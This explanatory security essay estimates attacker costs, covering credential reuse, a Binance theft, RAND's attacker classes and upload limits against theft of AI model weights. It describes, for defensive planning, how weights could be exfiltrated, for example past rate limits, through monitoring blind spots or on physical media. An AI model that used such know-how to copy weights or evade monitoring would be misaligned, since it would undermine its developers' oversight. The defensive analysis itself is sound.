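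If an attack path has steps that take 10, 5 and 20 hours on average, the whole path takes 35 hours on average. Suppose the attacker finds an alternative to the 20-hour step that also takes 20 hours on average. The simplest models add the two success rates, which cuts the average for that stage to 10 hours and the total to 25. This is correct if two people each work on one alternative, but the stage still takes 20 hours of labour, so the attack costs the same as before. One person dividing their time between the alternatives would still take 35 hours on average.

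Means are misleading here too, as they were for human-chosen passwords. If the time to success is exponentially distributed with a mean of 100 hours, one attacker in ten succeeds within 11 hours. If there is any chance that the attack never works, the mean is infinite, even when a quick success is very likely. A table of success rates by budget, like the one for the invented firm, avoids both problems.

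*Making Sound Cyber Security Decisions Through a Quantitative Metrics Approach* (Sanders, 2011) presents ADVISE, a simulation method that also models the attacker's choices. Each attack step has a cost, a duration, a chance of success and a chance of detection. Each simulated attacker has skills and goals, and weighs cost, risk and payoff differently when choosing the next step. In one example, a step costs $6,000 and succeeds 40% of the time, and the defender detects 10% of successes and 40% of failures. An attacker who repeats this step until it works or is detected has a 56% chance of succeeding undetected.

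Sanders used the method to test the value of adding a buffer network between a company's office computers and its industrial control system. In the simulation, the buffer gave better protection against data theft by a nation-state, a lone hacker or an ordinary employee. It made no difference to an employee with administrator rights, or to a terrorist who wanted to take over the control server. A single cost figure would have hidden these differences. Analysts supply every probability and preference, so the simulation can only show what follows from their assumptions.

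### When one credential opens many doors

Adding the costs of attack steps gives the right total only if completing one step doesn't make another cheaper. In real organisations it often does. Suppose a file is protected by three logins, each of which would cost an attacker $10,000 to get past. The sum is $30,000, but if the same administrator's password works for all three, the attacker pays $10,000.

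The same error can occur when combining probabilities. If an attacker has a 10% chance of getting past each of two barriers and the barriers are independent, the chance of getting past both is 1%. If the same stolen account gets the attacker past both, the chance is 10%. An analyst who misses the shared account and multiplies the probabilities will overstate the system's strength tenfold.

Attack graphs can represent some of this if their points stand for everything the attacker holds, including passwords, and not just the machine the attacker has reached. The contractor's password would then appear once, with arrows to every system that accepts it. The analyst still has to find out which systems those are, which is difficult because employees who reuse passwords seldom tell anyone.

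Attackers can also spread costs across organisations. If the contractor works for 20 firms and uses the same login details at each, the $10,000 that the attacker spends on the password and the second login check comes to $500 per firm. Littlewood and colleagues noted a similar effect within a single system, where some vulnerabilities allow many further breaches with little extra effort, so they expected breaches to come in clusters.

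Dependence can also help the defender. A clumsy attempt to bribe an employee may lead the firm to check every account and update every server, which would close the contractor path too. An attacker who wants to keep several paths open may therefore avoid the cheapest one if it is likely to attract attention.

### Costs that fall while the system stays the same

Mansourzadeh and Somayaji argue that a system can be relatively secure one day and hopelessly insecure the next, without any change to the system, because attackers have learned something. They describe an attack as a search through possible actions, and knowledge as whatever narrows the search. For example, a four-digit PIN has 10,000 possibilities, but an attacker who learns that the owner chose a birthday, written as day and month, has only 366 to try.

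The same thing can happen to the invented firm. Before anyone knows of the flaw in its file server, an attacker on the contractor path would need a zero-day. If that costs $500,000, the contractor path costs $525,000 and the cheapest way in is the $160,000 bribe. Then the server's maker publishes a patch, and the flaw becomes an N-day that costs $5,000 to exploit. The estimated cost of attacking the firm drops from $160,000 to $30,000 that day and stays there until the firm installs the patch.

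If this happens six times a year and the firm takes ten days to install each patch, attacking it costs $30,000 on 60 days of the year and $160,000 on the rest. An attacker in a hurry will probably face the higher price. A patient one can collect the contractor's password in advance, wait for the next patch and pay the lower price. For a patient attacker, the cost of attacking a system is therefore the minimum over time as well as over paths.

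Mansourzadeh and Somayaji propose two measures of how well defenders limit the reuse of attackers' knowledge, but they concede that nobody can calculate these for a real system. Defenders can still apply the idea. Updating quickly shortens the periods when attacks cost little, and giving contractors different login details at each firm stops an attacker from reusing at one firm what they learned at another.

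### The Binance theft

On 29 October 2026, hackers stole about $6.3 billion from Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange. The attack had begun in June, when an engineer on Binance's wallet development team downloaded a tool that the hackers had tampered with. A person familiar with the incident said the hackers had advertised the tampered version so that it appeared above the genuine one in search results (The Straits Times, *Binance hackers used fake job interview in US$6.3 billion attack*, 2026).

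After detecting the infection, Binance cut off the attackers' access by replacing the computer and resetting the engineer's credentials. By then, as Constantin (2026) reports in *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack*, the attackers had learned what the engineer was responsible for and who the engineer's colleagues were. In 1993, Littlewood and colleagues described this kind of gain in knowledge with the example of an attacker who has tried many passwords without success. The attacker has ruled out those passwords and could sell that knowledge to someone else.

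In September, someone posing as a project director at a fictitious company contacted a second engineer, who was looking for a new job. After several rounds of interviews, including a video call with the supposed chief executive, the engineer downloaded a coding test that contained malware. On 20 October the attackers used this engineer's computer and one of Binance's internal AI tools to take control of two wallet developers' systems. Nine days later, they combined one developer's credentials with the other's computer and ran a malicious script against the service that signs wallet transactions.

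They took 233.46 million units of the cryptocurrency XRP in the first four minutes, then moved on to others, including bitcoin. Binance found no evidence of a leaked wallet key, according to its *Security Incident Update*. As with Heartbleed, the strength of the cryptography didn't matter, because the attackers could use a service that signed transactions for them. Schneier made the same point in 1999 about the email encryption program PGP, noting that people worried about the length of its keys although recording what the user typed was much easier.

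Each stage reduced the work needed for the next. The attackers learned whom to target from the June infection, and the September infection gave them a computer from which they could reach both developers. That same intrusion let them get past two seemingly separate controls by using one developer's credentials on the other's computer. The AI tool added an arrow to the attack graph that could not have appeared in any graph Binance drew before introducing the tool.

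Nobody has published what the operation cost. If it took 20 people five months at $20,000 a month each, the total would be $2 million. Binance's efforts froze about $2.85 billion of the stolen assets, leaving $3.45 billion. Even if the thieves can turn only a tenth of that into usable money, they gain $345 million, more than 170 times the assumed cost. By the gain test, such an attack is worth trying if its chance of success is above 0.6%.

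Binance says it stopped 57 suspected North Korea-linked threats in 2026. The FBI attributes the theft to a North Korean group, which North Korea denies. If one group had made all 57 attempts at $2 million each and succeeded on the 58th, it would have spent $116 million, a third of the assumed gain. Most of the 57 probably cost much less. A defender who stops 57 of 58 attacks can therefore still be a profitable target when the prize is this large.

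Raising the cost of the attack to $20 million, ten times the assumed figure, would still have left it worth trying with a 6% chance of success. The alternative is to limit how much attackers can steal. During the theft, Binance had to develop new procedures for revoking the attackers' permissions, and the last unauthorised transfer came nearly four hours after the first. If the signing service had needed approval from a separate system to move more than $10 million, then on the same assumptions the thieves would have gained about $1 million, half the cost of the attack. An exchange of Binance's size probably couldn't work with such a low limit, but a $100 million limit would still have cut the gain by a factor of more than 30.

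## Estimating the cost for a state that wants AI model weights

Binance froze almost half of the stolen coins, and a lower transfer limit would have reduced the loss. Neither remedy helps the owner of an AI model once a thief has copied its weights. Nobody can take the copy back, and the thief can run the model without the developer's restrictions and without paying to train it. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) cites training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra.

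The methods for estimating attacker cost work worst for states, which are the most capable thieves. States reuse exploits across many operations and can send spies as well as hackers.

### RAND's five classes of attacker

RAND's researchers interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies, who helped them sort attack operations into five categories of operational capacity, OC1 to OC5.

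| Class | People | Time | Budget, up to | What the attacker already has |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1, amateur attempts | One, with limited expertise | Several days | $1,000 | Nothing |
| OC2, professional opportunistic efforts | One capable professional | Several weeks | $10,000 | Personal hacking infrastructure |
| OC3, cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals | Several months | $1 million | Major attack infrastructure |
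| OC4, standard operations by leading institutions | 100, including spies and specialists in physical operations | A year | $10 million | Vast infrastructure and state help, such as legal cover |
| OC5, top-priority operations by the most capable institutions | 1,000, with expertise years ahead of anything public | Years | $1 billion | Infrastructure and access built up over decades |

An insider, who has far less money and skill than a syndicate but has access to the organisation, also counts as OC3. Two years later, RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore et al., 2026) applied the same definitions to the theft of research ideas.

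The budgets cover one operation and exclude whatever the attacker already owns. The definitions don't specify whether the budgets include pay. At the $20,000 a month assumed for the Binance thieves, OC4's 100 people would cost $24 million a year, well over the OC4 budget, so it is safer to read the headcount and the budget as separate descriptions of the attacker. The Binance theft, at an assumed cost of $2 million, exceeds the OC3 budget and would count as OC4.

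RAND estimates that the top cyber powers can each run more than 100 OC4 operations a year, but only a handful of OC5 operations. Public budgets make this plausible. The US Department of Defense set aside at least $3.7 billion for cyber operations in 2020, so a $1 billion operation spread over three years would have taken about 9% of that each year. North Korea allegedly invests $400 million to $800 million in cyber operations, so the same operation would take 42% to 83% of that each year.

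RAND defines five security levels, SL1 to SL5, each meant to thwart the attacker class of the same number. It says a system at SL1 to SL4 "can likely thwart" its attackers, but makes a weaker claim for SL5, that such a system "could plausibly be claimed to thwart most" top-priority operations. In 2024 RAND considered SL5 impossible to achieve. In *Security*, a May 2025 talk, Thiergart (2025), a leader of an industry group working towards SL5, estimated that most leading AI companies were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3.

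*Securing AI Model Weights* lists 38 ways of getting closer to the weights, from exploiting unpatched software to military takeover, as a basis for deciding which protections belong at which level. Experts rated how feasible each was for each class of attacker, from 1 (low) to 5 (high). Eight of the attacks scored 1 for OC1 to OC3 but higher for OC4 or OC5. Companies that plan only for criminals may never have considered these eight.

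A score describes a single attempt against an average technology company with basic security, so it can't give the chance of stealing weights from a well-defended AI company. The researchers set each score at a rough centre of expert opinion rather than an exact average, and most experts rated only a minority of the attacks.

### What a reused exploit costs a state

RAND warns against a common way of estimating attack cost, which is to quote the price of buying or developing the exploit. Its example is the claim that "it costs $500,000 to buy or develop a Chrome remote code execution vulnerability". A state that already has such an exploit pays only the marginal cost of using it again but, as with the phone exploit chains, risks losing it at each use. Together, these two points give a formula:

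cost of one use = marginal cost + chance of exposure × replacement value.

Suppose preparing the Chrome exploit for a new target costs $5,000 and each use has a 2% chance of exposing it. The expected cost of one use is then $5,000 + 2% × $500,000 = $15,000, about a thirtieth of the quoted price.

The replacement value can differ from the purchase price. If the state has three equivalent exploits in reserve, or expects the maker to patch this one next month, losing it matters less. If the state is using the exploit against 50 other targets, exposure could end those operations too, and the loss could far exceed $500,000.

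The formula can change which attack path is cheapest. Once the fictional engineering firm patches its file server, the path that starts with the contractor's stolen password needs a $500,000 zero-day. Suppose a state already has a suitable zero-day and the $750,000 pair of browser exploits, and that the marginal cost and the chance of exposure are the same as before. Suppose also that approaching an employee has a 10% chance of exposing a recruiter whose cover would cost $500,000 to rebuild.

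| Path after the firm patches its server | Attacker who buys everything | State that already has the exploits |
|---|---|---|
| Exploit chain | $800,000 | $50,000 + $5,000 + 2% × $750,000 = $70,000 |
| Contractor's password and a zero-day | $525,000 | $25,000 + $5,000 + 2% × $500,000 = $40,000 |
| Bribed employee | $160,000 | $160,000 + 10% × $500,000 = $210,000 |

Patching the server raises the cost of the cheapest path from $30,000 to $160,000 for an ordinary attacker, but only to $40,000 for the state. The order of the paths by cost also reverses. Bribery was the cheapest path for the attacker who buys everything but is the most expensive for the state.

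Defenders have little influence on the price of exploits, but they can greatly change the chance of exposing one. If better monitoring raises that chance from 2% to 20%, the cost of the state's cheapest path rises from $40,000 to $130,000. An analyst who priced attacks only from brokers' lists would miss this increase.

A state still pays the full development price for anything it has to build for one target. RAND distinguishes vulnerabilities in widely used software, which states find worth stockpiling, from vulnerabilities in whatever a particular target runs. A company that protects its weights with a small amount of unusual code denies the attacker a ready-made exploit. That code has to be well written, though, because fewer people have looked for its flaws.

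### Why the estimates are least reliable for states

The experts agreed much more about OC1 to OC3 than about OC4 and OC5. They disagreed most about attacks other than ordinary hacking, such as bribery, physical intrusion and tampering with supplies. They also disagreed about whether states have large numbers of zero-days, which greatly affects the result of the formula above.

An average can hide disagreement between experts. If one expert thinks stealing the weights would cost $1 million and another thinks $1 billion, the ordinary average is about $500 million and the geometric average about $32 million. A defender would do better to know both estimates and the reasons for them.

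Secrecy also biases the evidence. Many of the national security experts who spoke to RAND said that the vast majority of the highly resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. Successful attacks probably stay hidden more often than failed ones. Suppose states make 100 attempts at $10 million each and half succeed, and that outsiders learn of 60% of the failures but only 10% of the successes. They would then know of 30 failures and 5 successes, and would calculate a cost of $70 million per success when the true figure is $20 million.

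Methods that don't involve hacking are hard to price. The experts who advised Brass-Gershovich and colleagues rated human sources as the most serious threat to research ideas. An analyst can guess the size of a bribe, but blackmail may cost almost nothing. If a state gets its own agent hired at the target company, the company pays the agent's salary. A government that can legally compel a company on its own soil to cooperate may not need to pay anything. RAND cautions that companies in countries whose intelligence services use such powers would find it much harder to protect their weights than its analysis implies.

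The weights may also be worth more to a state than any cost a defender can impose. If they were worth only the $200 million it cost to train them, a $1 billion OC5 operation would lose money, while a $10 million OC4 operation would break even with a 5% chance of success. But future models may be worth far more. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) focuses on a company close to fully automating AI research, whose models could speed up their own improvement. If a state valued such a model at $100 billion, a $1 billion operation would break even with a 1% chance of success. No attacker in RAND's scheme has a budget anywhere near $100 billion, so a defender can't make the attack unprofitable just by making it more expensive, and has to make it very unlikely to succeed.

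A competitor can imitate a model by training another on its answers, and AI companies are trying to prevent this. rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) relays Anthropic's concern that stealing the weights becomes comparatively more attractive as companies close such routes.

### Planning without a price

A defender can still use a budget band to decide what to build, because the defender needs to know only what the attacker could do, not exactly what it would cost. RAND assigned each protection to the lowest security level whose attackers scored above 1 on the attack it prevents, which requires a rough judgement about feasibility but no prices.

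The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that includes security engineers from leading AI companies, planned in the same way. Its March 2026 draft standard, by Thiergart and colleagues, derives its protections from the OC5 definition of an attacker. An attacker with 1,000 people and years to spend may recruit an employee, so the draft requires two people to approve sensitive operations on the weights. The attacker may also know of a flaw in an encryption device, so each link between sites must pass through two devices from different suppliers.

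The second device adds little to the attack's cost. If an exploit for each costs $500,000, needing both raises the price from 0.05% to 0.1% of an OC5 budget. But no attacker has a working exploit for every device at every moment. If a state has one for any given device 30% of the time, and the two devices are independent, it has exploits for both only 9% of the time. RAND's benchmarks specify two independent layers of security at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5. On the same assumptions, a state could get through all of them 9%, 0.8% and 0.007% of the time. Real layers share staff and suppliers, so the true chances would be higher. A wealthy attacker can also wait until it has everything it needs.

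Planning by budget band is also useful because some protections, such as shielded buildings and AI chips with better built-in security, take years to build. The draft covers only protections that take this long. The task force wants companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to activate it within six months of deciding to. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a US think tank, estimates in a published plan that full-scale SL5 data centres would cost tens of billions of dollars. That is many times the budget of an OC5 operation, but the same buildings would protect many models against many attackers.

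The budgets in the definitions go out of date as AI makes attacks cheaper. A Windows exploit that costs $2,000 in tokens with Mythos Preview fits within an OC2 budget, but the same work by a human expert costs roughly $44,000 and does not fit. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report September 2026* (2026) describes lone individuals and state services using similar AI tools to automate attacks. A company that plans for a $10,000 attacker with the skills of 2024 will underestimate what $10,000 can buy now. Repeating the feasibility ratings regularly would correct this, and the classes could keep their names.

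### Weight size divided by rate

One part of the problem does allow a proper calculation. Weights are unusually large files, and a company can limit how much data leaves the computers that hold them. Ryan Greenblatt proposed this in 2024 in Redwood Research's *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits*. The minimum time to copy the weights over the network is

days = size of the weights / data allowed out per day.

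If a device limits outgoing data to 100 gigabytes a day, stealing a one-terabyte model takes ten days. Like the withdrawal limit that Binance lacked, this slows the theft even if the attacker controls every computer behind the limit. An attacker with $1 billion needs as many days as one with $1,000, because money can't raise a limit built into the hardware.

Thiergart and colleagues' draft keeps the weights in isolated areas called Weight Enclaves, with a hardware cap on outgoing data as the last line of defence. They intend the cap to prevent theft even when nobody notices the attempt. Anything too large for the cap has to travel on encrypted physical media. They assume that the weights are much larger than the output the company needs to send out, and they require other controls where this is false.

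The assumption is doubtful for a popular chatbot. In *Text Compression Can Help Secure Model Weights*, Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues estimate that OpenAI produces about one terabyte of text a day, and that a leading model is about the same size. A limit that lets all this text through could therefore let an attacker copy out the weights in about a day. A commenter on their post thought both figures were probably between one and ten terabytes per data centre, which gives a range of 2.4 hours to ten days.

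Rinberg and colleagues propose compressing outgoing text so that a company can set a tighter limit without turning away users. They found that language models can compress typical chatbot text to about a tenth of its size, so a theft that would take one day would take ten. Asking the model to shorten its answers first extends that to about 20 days. In an experimental method, a small model outside the limit sends yes-or-no questions to the large model and receives only one-bit answers. This could extend the theft to 250 days, but it doesn't yet work reliably.

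Even 250 days is a modest work factor by the standards of cryptography. Halving the outgoing data adds only one bit, and going from one day to 250 adds only eight. The result is therefore sensitive to errors in the inputs. If traffic at busy times is double the average, the limit has to be twice as high and the time halves. If five sites each hold a copy of the weights, the defender has to add up the limits of all five. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera et al., 2026) also showed that weights can be made much smaller than their normal size, so a safe calculation uses the smallest size at which the model is still useful.

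A theft that takes days also gives the defender time to notice. If the chance of detection is p each day, the chance that the theft finishes unnoticed after T days is (1 − p)^T. The table assumes a one-terabyte model and a 10% daily chance of detection. The last column also assumes a 50% chance that the monitoring can't detect this attacker at all.

| Data allowed out per day | Days needed | Chance of finishing unnoticed | With a possible blind spot |
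|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 gigabytes | 1 | 90% | 95% |
| 100 gigabytes | 10 | 35% | 67% |
| 50 gigabytes | 20 | 12% | 56% |
| 4 gigabytes | 250 | Practically 0% | 50% |

The possible blind spot in the monitoring matters more than any of the limits. If the monitoring might not work, slowing the theft helps only if it takes longer than the weights stay valuable. If a better model replaces this one after two years, a limit of about 1.4 gigabytes a day is enough even without detection. That is less than a seven-hundredth of the text that Rinberg and colleagues estimate OpenAI sends out each day. A model used only for internal research might be able to work within such a limit because it doesn't serve millions of users.

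This helps explain why the experts RAND consulted argued so heatedly about rate limits. Some called them extremely useful and compatible with normal work, while others thought they were ineffective and very damaging to normal work. Either view can be right, depending on how much data the company has to send out. Anthropic has used such limits since at least May 2025. Its *Activating ASL3 Protections* explains that the company can block suspicious traffic when it detects unusual bandwidth use. Anthropic expected the limits to eventually become low enough that an attacker would find it very difficult to copy the weights before being detected.

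### What the limit does not cover

The calculation applies only to weights that leave through the limited connection. One terabyte fits on a fingernail-sized memory card, so someone who gets a copy onto a card and carries it out needs only minutes, however low the limit is. The physical media that the draft requires for large transfers are another possible way out. Two-person approval, guards and encryption have to protect those media, and a simple division can't measure the strength of these protections.

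An attacker could also tamper with the limiting device before the company installs it, or find a forgotten copy of the weights on another system. The limit does not stop someone who uses the model inside the building or feeds it corrupted data to sabotage its work.

A limit on outbound data also fails to protect research ideas. Thiergart pointed out in 2025 that an algorithmic secret can be a few lines of code. At four gigabytes a day, a page of text gets out in a fraction of a second. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that such ideas can also leak in a brief conversation.

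A company that protects its weights with a 250-day limit should therefore still estimate its overall security strength from the cheapest remaining path. The limit does help push attackers towards paths that involve people, which tend to be riskier for a state because a captured agent is a greater loss than a patched exploit, and a trial may reveal who sent the agent.

### The chance that a state fails within a set time

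A defender could state the chance that an attack fails instead of a price. For example, a company might claim that a top-priority operation by one of the most capable states (OC5) has an 85% chance of failing to steal the weights within two years. This is close to the security function of Littlewood and colleagues, with the attacker's effort fixed at OC5 and time as the variable.

Such a statement has advantages over a cost in dollars. It covers bribery and blackmail without putting a price on them, and it stays the same whether the state paid for its exploits this year or ten years ago. It can also account for detection. Most importantly, a government can use it to judge whether the weights will still be safe when it needs them to be.

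It also has to specify the period and the number of attackers. If the risk stays constant, an 85% chance of holding out for two years becomes 67% for five years. If three states try independently for two years, the chance that all of them fail is only 61%. RAND's definition of SL5 gives neither a period nor a probability. It requires stopping most top-priority operations, so a system that stopped two-thirds of them would qualify, but the chance that three independent operations would all fail is only 30%.

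The main weakness of this measure is that it is hard to check. Two years without a known theft is weak evidence, because a successful thief would try to keep the theft secret. Experts would also disagree about the percentage for the same reasons they disagree about OC5 attacks in general.

Tests can narrow the range somewhat. IFP's plan recommends quarterly exercises in which US intelligence and military hackers attack important AI systems with zero-days, physical intrusion and insiders' credentials. If the attackers failed in all eight exercises over two years, the company could reasonably claim that they had less than a 31% chance of success in each, by the same reasoning as for tasks that AI agents never solve. Claiming less than 15% by the same standard would require 19 failures in a row, which would take nearly five years, and the system and the attackers' tools would both change in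 that time. An exercise is also much smaller than an operation with 1,000 people and years to prepare.

A percentage is therefore still a judgement, but the reasons behind it are easier to examine. A company could publish the range of its experts' estimates alongside the results of the exercises, the class of attacker and the period. If the estimates ran from 20% to 90%, readers would see that the experts disagreed widely, which a single security level would not show.

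### Whether any level is enough

Some of the experts RAND consulted believed no system could ever be a significant hurdle for an OC5 operation. Others thought SL3 protections were already enough against every attacker. RAND itself held in 2024 that standard products and practices could not defend an internet-connected system against a determined and capable state.

Sceptics who doubt that AI developers can stop the most capable state attackers have a good deal of evidence. RAND's list of organisations severely breached despite investing heavily in security includes US intelligence agencies, Google, Microsoft and the Iranian nuclear programme. IFP's plan states that no existing facility can both make full use of leading AI systems and defend them against top state operations. According to rud.is, Anthropic acknowledged in August 2026 that its protections are not designed to stop states with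 new zero-day chains, and that no leading developer can yet stop them. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* says the company had expected strong protection against misuse by state-level actors to be difficult or impossible to achieve alone.

Companies may also refuse the measures that would help most. It is hard to keep a network fully isolated while offering a product that millions of people use online, and RAND found that the measures most disruptive to productivity and culture were among the most controversial. Thiergart asked in 2025 whether a company could still run its models for users under SL5.

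Protection can be worth having even if a determined state would eventually succeed. If a company's defences stop OC4 operations, a state can't use one of the hundred or more it runs each year. It has to use one of its handful of top-priority operations and give up another target. A state might do this for the most valuable weights in the world, but it probably couldn't do so for every AI company at once. This loss is real but hard to express in dollars. The defences also stop criminal groups, which have neither the staff nor the time for an OC5 operation.

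Delaying an attacker also helps, since weights lose much of their value once better models exist. Thiergart argued that the effort was worth making partly because defenders can make attacks "a lot more expensive", though Thiergart estimated that it was already about three years late.

The disagreement matters most for decisions a company makes before it trains a model. If it believes a state has a 10% chance of stealing the weights within two years, it may decide to spend more on security and go ahead. At 70%, more spending on the same defences may not be enough. The company would have to plan for a hostile state having the model, which could mean warning governments early and helping other organisations fix the flaws the model could exploit. If the consequences of theft would be unacceptable, the remaining option is to delay training until the chance is lower.
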